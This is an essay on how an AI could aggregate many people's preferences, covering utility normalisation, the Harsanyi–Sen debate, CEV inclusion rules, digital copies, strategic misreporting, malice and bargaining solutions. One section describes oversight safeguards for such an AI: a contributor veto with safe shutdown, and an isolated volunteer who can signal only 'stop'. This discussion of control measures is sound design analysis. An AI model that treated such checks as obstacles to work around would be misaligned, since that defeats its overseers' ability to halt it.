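In the first table, Ana and Ben both rated the middle outcome 0.6, so each is indifferent between that outcome and a 60% chance of their favourite. The middle outcome may give each of them 60% of the possible gain in well-being, or it may give them 45% and they rate it higher because they dislike risk. Their choices are the same either way. In the second case, the middle outcome still has the highest sum of utilities, 1.2, but its total well-being is only 0.9, less than the 1 that either favourite provides.

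John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). He added that even the use of a sum is a convention. We could square each person's expected utility (if it is never negative) and the new numbers would still rank every gamble correctly, but the group function would no longer be a weighted sum of them. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he considered replies based on the formal theory of measurement. He conceded that one drew attention to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it was enough to answer the objection.

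Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer by starting with someone who is already a utilitarian. She ranks outcomes by total well-being, using her own measure, which is comparable between people. They then ask her to rank gambles in a way that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respects unanimous preferences. In the example, she ranks either favourite (total 1) above the middle outcome (total 0.9), so the conditions require her to rank a coin toss between the favourites above it too. But Ana and Ben both prefer the middle outcome to the toss, so she can't meet the conditions and also respect their unanimous preference.

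Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's well-being can vary independently enough, a utilitarian can meet Harsanyi's requirements only when her measure of each person's well-being is itself a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for that person. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that anyone else who accepts the requirements must maximise a weighted sum of the same utilities, though the weights may be unequal. This seems to me a strong reply to Sen, but a utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious about gambles can still escape it by refusing to follow their unanimous preferences about gambles.

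Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether there was any separate quantity that Harsanyi failed to measure. The early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but she argues that their word "well-being" did not specify a single way to measure how much better. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to make the term precise by using gambles. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup", though she is tentative about what the older word meant.

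Greaves explicitly sets aside comparisons between people, and Fleurbaey and Mongin start with a utilitarian who can already make them. So even if both replies succeed, neither puts Ana's and Ben's utilities on a common scale.

### Putting everyone on one scale

*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists four ways economists have tried to construct a common scale for comparing people's utility. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest difference a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Others use survey answers about happiness, which assumes that Ana's 7 out of 10 means the same as Ben's. Harsanyi proposed imagining that we might turn out to be any member of society, with that person's tastes, and asking which life we would prefer. The fourth approach is normalisation, which uses only each person's own utility function.

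The best-known rule equalises the range, putting everyone on the 0-to-1 scale of the first table. Subtract a person's lowest utility from each of their numbers, then divide by the distance between their highest and lowest:

*normalised utility = (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest)*

Adding up the results gives relative utilitarianism, a name that comes from the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens.

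Another rule gives each person's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. A person's variance is the average squared difference between each option's utility and that person's average utility. Dividing the person's utilities by the square root of this variance, called the standard deviation, gives everyone a variance of 1.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose Ana values four options at 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, while Ben values them at 0, 1, 1 and 0. These numbers already run from 0 to 1, so the range rule adds them as they are. For the variance rule, Ana's average is 0.2625 and her standard deviation is about 0.426. Ben's average is 0.5, and each of his values is 0.5 away from it, so his standard deviation is 0.5.

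| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum, equal range | Ana ÷ 0.426 | Ben ÷ 0.5 | Sum, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 | 0 | **2.35** |
| Second | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 0.12 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The range rule treats the move from worst option to best as equally important for everyone, so it picks the second option, where Ben gets all he wants and Ana gets a little. The variance rule treats the typical spread of each person's utilities as equal. Most of the options are nearly the same to Ana, so this rule stretches her scale more than Ben's and picks the first option.

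Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the case for variance in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They want a rule that gives everyone "equal say", and one of their two ways to make this precise starts from the fact that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result. If we plot each person's utilities as a point, with one dimension for each option, we can measure their say by the distance from that point to the nearest point representing indifference. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. But if the distance is the largest gap on any one option, equal say gives the range rule instead, so the argument depends on how we measure distance.

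Their other argument borrows from the theory of voting power. It assumes complete uncertainty about what everyone else wants and considers giving one person slightly more weight. People have equal say if this extra weight would raise the expected utility of the outcome, measured by the recipient's own normalised numbers, by the same amount whoever received it. Only normalising by variance meets this condition. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, we get a different rule, which equalises the average difference in utility between two options.

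They also give a case against the range rule, using moral theories, which raise the same problem when someone is unsure which to believe. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that forbids all lies. A murderer at the door asks about her family. The range rule gives the difference between lying and not lying on the strict theory the same weight as the difference between those two extremes on the utilitarian one, so the 1% prevails and she must not lie. People who divide the world into acceptable and unacceptable outcomes would get the same advantage over people with more graded preferences, as Ben does to a small degree in the table.

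Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If the objection is right, equal say fits merging people's preferences better than it fits moral uncertainty, their main topic.

Stuart Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) gives another interpretation of some of these rules. If an enemy were about to choose whatever is worst for you, the most utility you would give up to make the choice yourself is your range. Dividing by the range therefore treats the most each person would give up as equal. If the choice would otherwise be random, the most you would give up is the distance from your average to your maximum. In the example, that is about 0.74 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Dividing by these amounts favours Ben, so the AI picks the second option again. Variance has no such interpretation, because it squares the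 utilities.

Armstrong's question makes it easier to see what each rule equalises, but what each person gives up is still measured in their own units of utility. We need a further reason to treat what Ana gives up as equal to what Ben gives up.

### Which options are on the list?

All these rules depend on which options we include. Suppose the AI discovers a fifth option, worth 0 to Ana and −1 to Ben. Nobody wants it, but Ben's range is now 2 instead of 1, so the normalisation halves the differences between his options. The first option now scores 1.5 and the second still scores 1.05, so the range rule switches to the first. Arrow made this objection in 1951.

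An even smaller change can alter the variance rule's choice. If we return to the original four options and add a copy of the first, identical except for the colour of the ink on the proposal, the standard deviations become 0.482 for Ana and 0.490 for Ben. Ana's favourite, the option we listed twice, now scores 2.07 and the second option scores 2.14, so the AI switches from the first to the second. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong shows that the range rule is the only one of five such rules unaffected by duplicates. We could repair the variance rule by giving each option a probability and dividing it between copies, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a copy and how probable each option is.

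Impractical wishes cause more trouble for the range rule. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same everyday tastes, but Ana also wants the number of stars in the galaxy to be odd, and this matters to her nine times as much as everything else together. That wish takes up nine tenths of her scale and leaves only a tenth for her ordinary wishes, while Ben's ordinary wishes fill his whole scale. If both want the same seat on a train, his wish therefore counts ten times as much as hers, even though the two behave identically as long as nobody can change the number of stars.

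The AI could leave the stars out by normalising separately for each decision, using only the options available at the time. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule of this type can then produce cyclic choices. When there are only two options, the rule assigns the same utility difference to everyone who isn't indifferent, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Ana, Ben and Chloe would again choose the park over the school, the school over the clinic, and the clinic over the park.

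The authors prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions that might come up, assigning each a probability in advance. A wish about stars would then matter very little if nobody was likely to affect them. But a very powerful AI might be able to affect them, and its designers would have to estimate how likely that was before they knew how much Ana's other wishes counted.

Other proposals use something more familiar to set the scale. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested giving an extra dollar the same value for everyone, then noticed a flaw. A dollar is usually worth more to someone who has less money, so making its value equal again shrinks that person's scale. They then receive even less, and so on until they have nothing. Fleurbaey and Zuber avoid this spiral by fixing the comparison at the poverty line, where an extra unit of consumption is given the same value for everyone.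 If people are averse to risk, anyone below the line then has priority over anyone above it. This is a sensible principle for distributing income, but it requires an agreed poverty line and a single measure of consumption, neither of which helps much when Ana and Ben disagree about forests.

### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the unweighted sum of utilities would give it nearly everything. Suppose Ana's utility is the square root of her resources, and Ben's is ten times the square root of his. Dividing a fixed stock between them to maximise the sum gives Ben about 99% of it.

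But Ben would make the same choices without the factor of ten, so his choices give us no more reason to call him a utility monster than to call Ana one. To describe a utility monster, we need a common scale on which its gains are larger than other people's.

Whether a normalisation should remove the utility monster depends on what the normalisation is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes. We might claim that everyone's best outcomes are equally good for them and their worst equally bad, in which case the monster's larger gains are an illusion. We might accept that it gains more, but reduce its influence out of fairness. Or we might think there is no fact about whether it gains more, and use the rule only to reach an acceptable agreement. The third seems the most promising for people deciding whether to share an AI, because they can accept a scale as fair without first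 settling how intense everybody's feelings are.

### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that the range rule follows from taking preferences seriously, and that this is a reason to stop equating well-being with getting what one prefers. This account of his argument comes from an AI-written summary that Grilo (2026) posted and Hausman called accurate.

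Suppose that how well off a person is depends only on how far the world matches their preferences. If we know only their ranking of the options, we can say whether they are at the top, at the bottom or somewhere in between. We can't compare two people who are both in between, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Counting the options above and below each person doesn't help, because the count depends on how we divide up the options. If preferences also have a numerical scale with a top and a bottom, Hausman thinks that only the 0-to-1 rule, which sets everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1, can be right. A person at the very bottom has none of their preferences satisfied, so anyone who says that Jill's bottom is lower than Ira's is appealing to something other than preferences, such as suffering.

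Hausman applies the rule to everything a person can conceive of, rather than to the options in a particular decision. People who are good at imagining bliss therefore count as worse off than others, because their lives fall further short of the best they can imagine. A commenter on the summary added that moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human, at least if bacteria have preferences. Hausman accepts that the rule is ethically implausible and blames the theory that led to it. Since morality requires comparisons of well-being, he concludes that well-being must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences.

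In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons: A critical note* (1996), Ruth Weintraub replies that his arguments for the 0-to-1 rule fail. She also argues that requiring a theory of well-being to allow ethically acceptable comparisons would threaten other plausible theories too.

An AI's designers could agree with Hausman about well-being and still combine people's preferences, because respecting people's wishes is a different aim from making their lives go well. But they couldn't then justify their scale for comparing preferences by saying it measures who is better off.

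### Finding a unit in people's own preferences

Some recent work tries to derive the comparisons from people's own choices. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) starts from choices that affect others. Someone who knowingly helps one neighbour at another's expense has traded one person's gain against another's, and society can use such trade-offs to help set weights. Hausman objected to a similar idea, arguing that whether Ira is better off than Jill shouldn't depend on what bystanders prefer. His objection is weaker if society uses the trade-offs only to help set weights, not to measure well-being.

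Caradonna and Raines look for a unit of comparison outside anyone's mind, and money is the easiest case. Suppose everyone's utility is the amount of money available plus some function of everything else. Ten more units of money then raise each person's utility by 10, whatever else they have, so a utility gain of 10 is equivalent to the same amount of money for everyone.

They generalise this to what they call a virtual commodity, a rule for changing any state of society into one with *t* more units of something. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding two amounts in turn must have the same effect as adding them together. The commodity is a common unit if, for every person *i*, every state *x* and every feasible amount *t*,

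*uᵢ(x plus t units) = uᵢ(x) + t*

A person's utility can be measured in units of a commodity when the person always wants more of it and when adding the same amount of it to two states never reverses how the person ranks them. We can check both conditions from rankings alone. Choosing a commodity fixes everyone's utilities except for added constants. The paper does not claim that these numbers measure what people feel. It also assumes that utilities change smoothly and that the possible states form a continuous region with at least two dimensions, such as all the lotteries that give every outcome some chance.

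Their theorem on group rankings concerns a planner who uses such utilities and accepts four conditions. She may compare one person's gain or loss with another's, but not their levels of utility. Her ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two. She approves of every Pareto improvement. Her ranking stays the same if people swap utility functions. If she can rank the states for every set of comparable utilities, she must rank them by the unweighted sum. The conditions are close to Arrow's, but the planner has a common unit of utility, so she doesn't need a dictator.

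This doesn't settle Ana and Ben's problem, because they still have to choose the unit. In the first table, consider lotteries over Ana's favourite, the middle outcome and Ben's favourite. One possible unit is a shift of ten percentage points of probability to the middle outcome, five from each favourite. Ana and Ben each gain 0.01 on their original scales, so the sum gives them equal weight. Another unit takes 4.5 points from Ana's favourite and 5.5 from Ben's. Ana now gains 0.015 and Ben 0.005, so treating these gains as equal means multiplying Ben's numbers by 3. Both units satisfy all the conditions, and by adjusting the split we can get any positive ratio of weights.

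Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that people need economic or ethical reasons to choose between units. For lotteries over sums of money, using a shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest as the unit gives relative utilitarianism. Other shifts of probability give Harsanyi's sum with other weights, and a different kind of unit gives John Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies people's gains. If preferences are varied enough, these rules and mixtures of them are the only possibilities, but this doesn't determine the weights.

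Ordinary money can also fail as a common unit when people's tastes differ. The paper compares two tax reforms that raise the same revenue from three households. The households' losses in money add up to 1.55 under the first reform and 1.31 under the second, but these figures have no common unit behind them. A valid unit is an equal percentage increase in everything each household consumes. Measured this way, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the first reform is better.

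A common unit may not exist. The virtual commodity can serve as one only if everyone wants more of it from every possible starting point, so the method fails if there is any state from which no change would please everybody. This happens when an AI has to divide a fixed amount between Ana and Ben and each wants as much as possible, because one can gain only if the other loses.

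## Whose preferences should count, and how much?

Even if Ana and Ben agree on a unit for comparing their utilities, they still have to decide who else to include in the sum and whether to weight everyone equally.

### Five claims to a share

A comment under Arbital's article on CEV describes five people who disagree about whose preferences should count. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Carol wants weight in proportion to present influence. Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, while Dennis wants it for every human who has ever lived. Evelyn wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter called these a tiny fraction of the plausible rules and didn't defend any of them, but there is a serious case for each.

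Under Alice's rule, nobody has to be told they matter less than someone else. Its weakness is that a child counts fully if born the day before the AI takes its census, but not at all if born the day after. The rule also favours whichever groups had the most children over the past century, which has little to do with fairness.

Bob can argue that animals' preferences should count because animals have a great deal at stake and can't speak for themselves. But insects vastly outnumber people, so if insects have preferences that an AI could extrapolate, human wishes would hardly affect the result.

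Carol's rule takes the least from anyone now in a position to object. Some people are rich because they worked or saved, but others inherited or seized their wealth, and her rule would make their advantage permanent. The commenter imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to be fair. The dictator could share all resources equally among living people or leave everything where it is, and people could justifiably complain about either. Under Carol's rule, though, the dictator's own wishes would get nearly all the weight.

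Dennis can point out that we already carry out dead people's wills, and that earlier generations built most of what the living enjoy. But demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born, so if everyone counted equally, the living would hold less than a tenth of the weight. Most of the dead left no record of what they wanted, so the AI would have to guess.

The people Evelyn counts might have the largest stake, because they could live with the results for longest. But the AI's actions affect who is born, so an AI that counted only the people who are born could choose whose preferences count. Evelyn avoids this by counting the people who would have existed if the AI had not acted. Many of them will never be born, and it is hard to say what we owe them.

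### Why Yudkowsky stops at the living

The commenter doubted that any of these rules was a strong Schelling point, meaning an answer that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. Yudkowsky thinks "everyone now alive" does stand out.

His argument depends on people choosing a procedure before they know its results. In the Arbital article, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would dislike a figure halfway between. They could still agree to have the AI weigh the evidence by the ordinary rules of scientific inference. Similarly, if Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, she has to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that her wishes will turn out closer to theirs.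 Nobody knows yet whether they will, so the group may as well have the AI extrapolate everybody's wishes.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. We might be wrong that animals matter morally, and including them from the start would make that error permanent. If we leave them out, extrapolated humans could still decide to protect them. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be horrifying, such as becoming god-emperors who rule over other suffering animals. Finally, animals aren't sponsoring the project or permitting it, and they won't be angry about being left out.

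He admits that the project's contributors could also use the first two reasons to justify extrapolating only themselves, because they might be wrong to include everyone else and other people's wishes might also be horrifying. So the case for including all living people and no one else rests on who can support or oppose the project. The same reasoning excludes the dead and any distant alien minds. If nearly all living people would want to include Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, he can be included later through their extrapolated wishes.

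Infants and uncontacted tribes can't oppose the project either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that they will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The second and third reasons also apply to animals, which will be present in the future and on whose behalf many people would take offence. Simplicity is the best of the four reasons, but it makes agreement on the boundary more likely without showing that the boundary is fair.

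Yudkowsky says that people who think animals deserve a share can use their own influence on the animals' behalf. He expects few people to gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, so a small group that strongly objects should prevail. Suppose that 5 people in 100 would each lose 0.2 if animal farming continued, and the other 95 would each gain 0.005. The losses would total 1 and the gains 0.475, so farming would stop. If each of the 95 gained 0.02 instead, the gains would total 1.9 and farming would continue. This calculation leaves out the animals' own suffering. A slaveholding society could have used the same procedure, extrapolating only free people's preferences and inviting abolitionists to use their influence on behalf of the slaves.

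### The "selfish bastards" problem

Arbital describes a case of this kind in which the victims are artificial. Suppose 90% of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would approve of creating artificial people as slaves, provided they themselves were among the owners. Their gains would be large enough to outweigh the objections of a strongly opposed minority. If the people building the AI are in that minority, why should they hand over control?

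The article added this case, along with a proposed solution, after the commenter had objected to equal weights. The solution works as follows.

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth.
2. It separately extrapolates the contributors to the project, weighted by their contributions, and asks whether they would accept the result for everyone. They can answer only yes or no.
3. If they accept, the AI carries out the result.
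4. If they refuse, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they refuse again, the AI shuts down safely and the project reconsiders or turns to some plan agreed in advance.

The AI has to keep both sides from acting strategically. It deletes any extrapolated person's worry about the veto, because otherwise the threat of a veto would shape the result before anyone voted. It also deletes any thought among the contributors that the fallback, or a fresh start, would suit them better, because they are supposed to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

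Yudkowsky chose this fallback because the people it excludes would have trouble complaining. If it is acceptable to act without regard for others, it is acceptable for the project to exclude these people. The argument works against someone who openly holds that principle, but less well if the AI has misjudged someone or if a mostly decent person also has some disregard for others. In the latter case, though, the fallback is meant to remove only that disregard.

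The check gives contributors no extra weight in the sum, but it gives them a veto, which can override a weight. In the first table, Ben's favourite wins if his numbers count three times as much as Ana's. If Ana could veto anything worth less than 0.5 to her, his favourite would lose however large his weight was. Among the contributors, weight depends on how much each has done, which might include how much money they gave. This is close to Carol's rule, applied to a smaller group. If both votes fail, control returns to the people running the project.

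The veto is still much weaker than full control, because the contributors can't choose or amend a result. How much power it gives them depends on what counts as "too horrible", which the article doesn't define. Almost everyone should welcome the veto if contributors reject only atrocities, but if they reject anything they strongly dislike, they can keep refusing until they get something close to what they want.

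Yudkowsky worries about this temptation too. He imagines ancient Greeks who build such a machine, look at the future it recommends, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. The contributor check uses extrapolated contributors partly to avoid this temptation. He also suggests a cruder safeguard, in which one volunteer looks at the result and can signal only "proceed" or "stop". The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that no other information gets out.

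### Counting copies

Any rule that counts each person equally gives people a reason to create more people who share their preferences. Critics of CEV have imagined a villain who learns that an AI will soon give every human equal weight. He scans his brain, makes a trillion digital copies of himself, and stores them in compressed form. He gives each copy one unique experience so that the AI can't dismiss them as duplicates. Everyone else on Earth combined then has less than 1% of the weight.

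We could treat very similar minds as one, but then millions of ordinary people who think alike would also lose most of their influence. We could count only people who were alive before copying was possible, but any cutoff date will favour someone. *After Alignment*, by RogerDearnaley and Herd, describes the simplest fix, in which digital copies of a person's mind share one vote per original human, and neither AIs nor animals have a vote.

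Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also discuss making people share their voting power with their copies. They point out that humans would need such rules too if we could reproduce as easily as software. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, governments would probably require permits, or a deposit large enough to support the children.

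Sharing votes doesn't help with digital minds that aren't copies of anyone. Suppose these minds are conscious and have interests as important as ours. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If we accept this and keep counting each being equally, a fast-growing digital population will outvote us. An equal basic income would also have to fall below what a human needs to survive, because the same money would be split among so many more recipients. If we give such minds less weight because they are digital, we have to explain how that differs from older doctrines of racial supremacy.

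Digital minds might have stronger claims individually as well. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need much less energy than a human body, for example, or live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. It might also feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pain. (They suggest that evolution made pain stronger than pleasure because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can gain it nearly as much.)

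*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper's argument conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans, by number and by individual capacity. The distinction matters when designing a group function, because normalisation can stop one digital mind from counting a million times as much as Ana but does nothing about a million minds that each count as much as she does. Sharing votes among copies addresses their number but not how much a single mind counts.

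Normalisation also has drawbacks here. Shulman and Bostrom note that rules for giving everyone "equal say" might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a person, if the thermostat has preferences at all. Such rules also ignore the emotions we ordinarily use to judge how much somebody wants something. They give powerful parties no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may refuse to take part. Weights based on bargaining power would solve that last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes perilously close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

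Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian who cares only about total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger. The arrangement would be hard to maintain once humans are a tiny minority. One idea is to create a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold it, though a villain could use the same method for worse ends. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that designing minds to consent in this way may be objectionable.

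### Overstating what you want

People can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben report their utilities to an AI that rescales each person's to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. This time there is a fourth option. Neither of them ranks anything below it, and Ben slightly prefers Ana's favourite to it.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum if both are honest | Sum if Ana exaggerates | Sum if both exaggerate |
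|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | **1.1** | **1** |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben's favourite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| Fourth option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the AI chooses the middle outcome. But Ana can make her favourite win by claiming that every other outcome is worthless to her, which lowers her reported value for the middle outcome from 0.6 to 0. If Ben does the same, the two favourites tie. A coin toss between them is really worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.55 to Ben, so both are worse off than if they had told the truth.

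In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting rule won't remove this problem. If a rule accepts whatever preferences people have, can produce at least three outcomes, and never leaves the result to chance, then either it always obeys one fixed person or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. If the AI instead picks a person at random and does what that person wants most, nobody has a reason to lie. But in this example that amounts to the same coin toss, which both people like less than the middle outcome.

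CEV is less vulnerable to lying, because the AI is supposed to model people's minds instead of asking them. But people might change what they want to suit the rule. A movement could teach its members to care about one goal and be indifferent to everything else, and under the 0-to-1 rule that goal would take up each member's whole scale. Extrapolation might undo the training, or the members might still endorse it however long they reflected.

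### Should malice count?

Suppose a thousand people would each gain 0.01 from watching Ben's public humiliation, and he would lose 1. The gains add up to 10, so maximizing the plain sum means humiliating him. Voting can be worse, because it ignores how much he loses. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that must choose any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote among extrapolated humans. If 51% of people agree about everything, their favourite option wins every such vote, even if they only slightly prefer it and it is terrible for everyone else.

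Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that AI should follow human preferences at all. Harsanyi gave a narrower answer in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in Sen and Williams, eds., *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), where he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He thought that we care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards Ana can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben. Ana still belongs to the moral community, but her wish to hurt Ben isn't counted.

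The economist Yew-Kwang Ng went further. He argued that society should ignore both malice and altruism when they go beyond any effect on a person's own welfare. The reason for ignoring altruism is less obvious. Suppose half of Ana's utility depends on her own gains and half on Ben's, while Ben cares only about himself. If *a* and *b* are their gains, the sum is

*(0.5a + 0.5b) + b = 0.5a + 1.5b*

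Ben's gains now count three times as much as Ana's, because she is generous and he isn't. Ana is arguably getting what she asked for, but people who know about the rule in advance have a reason to become less generous.

Harsanyi's exclusion also conflicts with the unanimity condition that Mennen used to defend weighted sums. Suppose Ana and Ben are feuding neighbours. Each values keeping their own garden at 0.4 and seeing the other's destroyed at 0.6. Each gets 0.4 if both gardens survive and 0.6 if both are destroyed, so both prefer the destruction. An AI that leaves out their malice would save the gardens against both their wishes. That seems the right choice, but the AI would no longer simply be serving the preferences people have.

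Somebody also has to decide which preferences are malicious. A person who wants a billionaire to have less may be envious, or may believe that such fortunes are unjust. Someone who wants a murderer to suffer may call it justice, and so may someone who wants heretics to suffer. A chess player wants her opponent to lose, but few people would call that malice. These cases differ in people's motives and beliefs, so the AI can't tell which preferences are malicious just from how people rank outcomes.

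Once some preferences are excluded, it is hard to decide which others should be. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers also exclude "unreasonable" preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Harsanyi excluded choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected that this makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The objection seems weaker against excluding malice, which is aimed at others, because a rash choice may harm only the person who makes it. But in both cases, someone else decides which of a person's wishes are genuine or acceptable.

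CEV doesn't need an outside judge to exclude a wish that the person would reject on reflection, such as Fred's wish to kill Steve in Yudkowsky's example. This doesn't help with a man who would still endorse his cruelty however long he reflected. Under the plan with the contributor check, the AI would exclude the cruel part of him only if the contributors first rejected the result for everyone. The AI's designers would also have to define in advance what counts as caring about other people.

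## Can bargaining rules settle the weights?

Ana and Ben could look for a deal that both would accept instead of the one with the best total. The buyer and seller of a house do this when they agree on a price without asking which of them enjoys money more. Economists call this a bargaining problem and describe it by the set of available deals, each written as a pair of utilities, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement. A party's gain is their utility under the deal minus their utility at the disagreement point, and nobody would sign a deal that gave them a negative gain.

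### Three rules for choosing a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash looked for a rule that picks one deal from any such set. Four conditions are enough to determine the rule. The deal must lie on the Pareto frontier. Rescaling one person's utilities must not change which deal the rule picks. If the situation looks the same after the two parties swap places, they must gain equally. And if some deals are removed but the chosen one remains, the choice must stay the same. Bargaining theorists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name.

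The only rule that meets all four picks the deal with the highest product of gains:

*(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)*

Here *u₁* and *u₂* are the parties' utilities under the deal, and *d₁* and *d₂* are their utilities at the disagreement point.

Oddly, the fourth condition can leave someone worse off when better deals become available. Suppose Ana and Ben both get 0 without a deal, and the frontier, with Ana's utility listed first, runs straight from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and then straight to (1, 0). Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). A discovery then moves the frontier out to a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any utility above 0 that Ana gets, Ben can now get more than before. But Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

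Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single rule. It replaces Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity, which rules out losses like Ben's. Each party gets the same fraction of the most they could hope for:

*(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)*

Here *m₁* is the most Ana could get from any deal that leaves Ben no worse off than at the disagreement point, and *m₂* is the same for Ben. The rule picks the best deal that satisfies the equation. After the discovery, it gives Ana and Ben about 0.77 each.

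In 1977 Kalai proposed a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. The simplest, equal gains, sets *u₁ − d₁* equal to *u₂ − d₂* and makes both as large as possible. Making more deals possible never hurts anyone under this rule, because the two gains rise together.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and equal gains can both be wasteful when a third person joins. Suppose Ana wants a park on a plot of land, Ben wants a school, and Chloe is equally happy with either. Each of them gets 0 if nothing is built. A coin toss between the park and the school is worth 0.5 to Ana, 0.5 to Ben and 1 to Chloe. Taken literally, both rules would limit Chloe to 0.5, because Ana and Ben can't both have more than that. Adding a step that gives Chloe the remaining 0.5 would fix this. Nash's rule doesn't need this step, because the product of gains rises whenever one person gains more and nobody gains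 less.

### One frontier, four answers

Suppose Ana gets *x*, Ben gets *y*, the frontier is *y = 2(1 − x²)*, and both get 0 without a deal. Ana can get at most 1, and Ben at most 2.

The plain sum is *x + 2 − 2x²*, which is highest where 1 − 4*x* = 0. Nash's product is 2*x* − 2*x³*, which is highest where 2 − 6*x²* = 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires *y* = 2*x*, because Ben's maximum is twice Ana's, and the equal-gains rule requires *y* = *x*. The last two columns of the table give the results when we multiply Ben's numbers by 3, apply the same rules, and convert his result back to the original scale.

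| Rule | Ana | Ben | Ana, after tripling | Ben, after tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.25 | 1.875 | 0.083 | 1.986 |
| Nash | 0.577 | 1.333 | 0.577 | 1.333 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.618 | 1.236 |
| Equal gains | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.307 |

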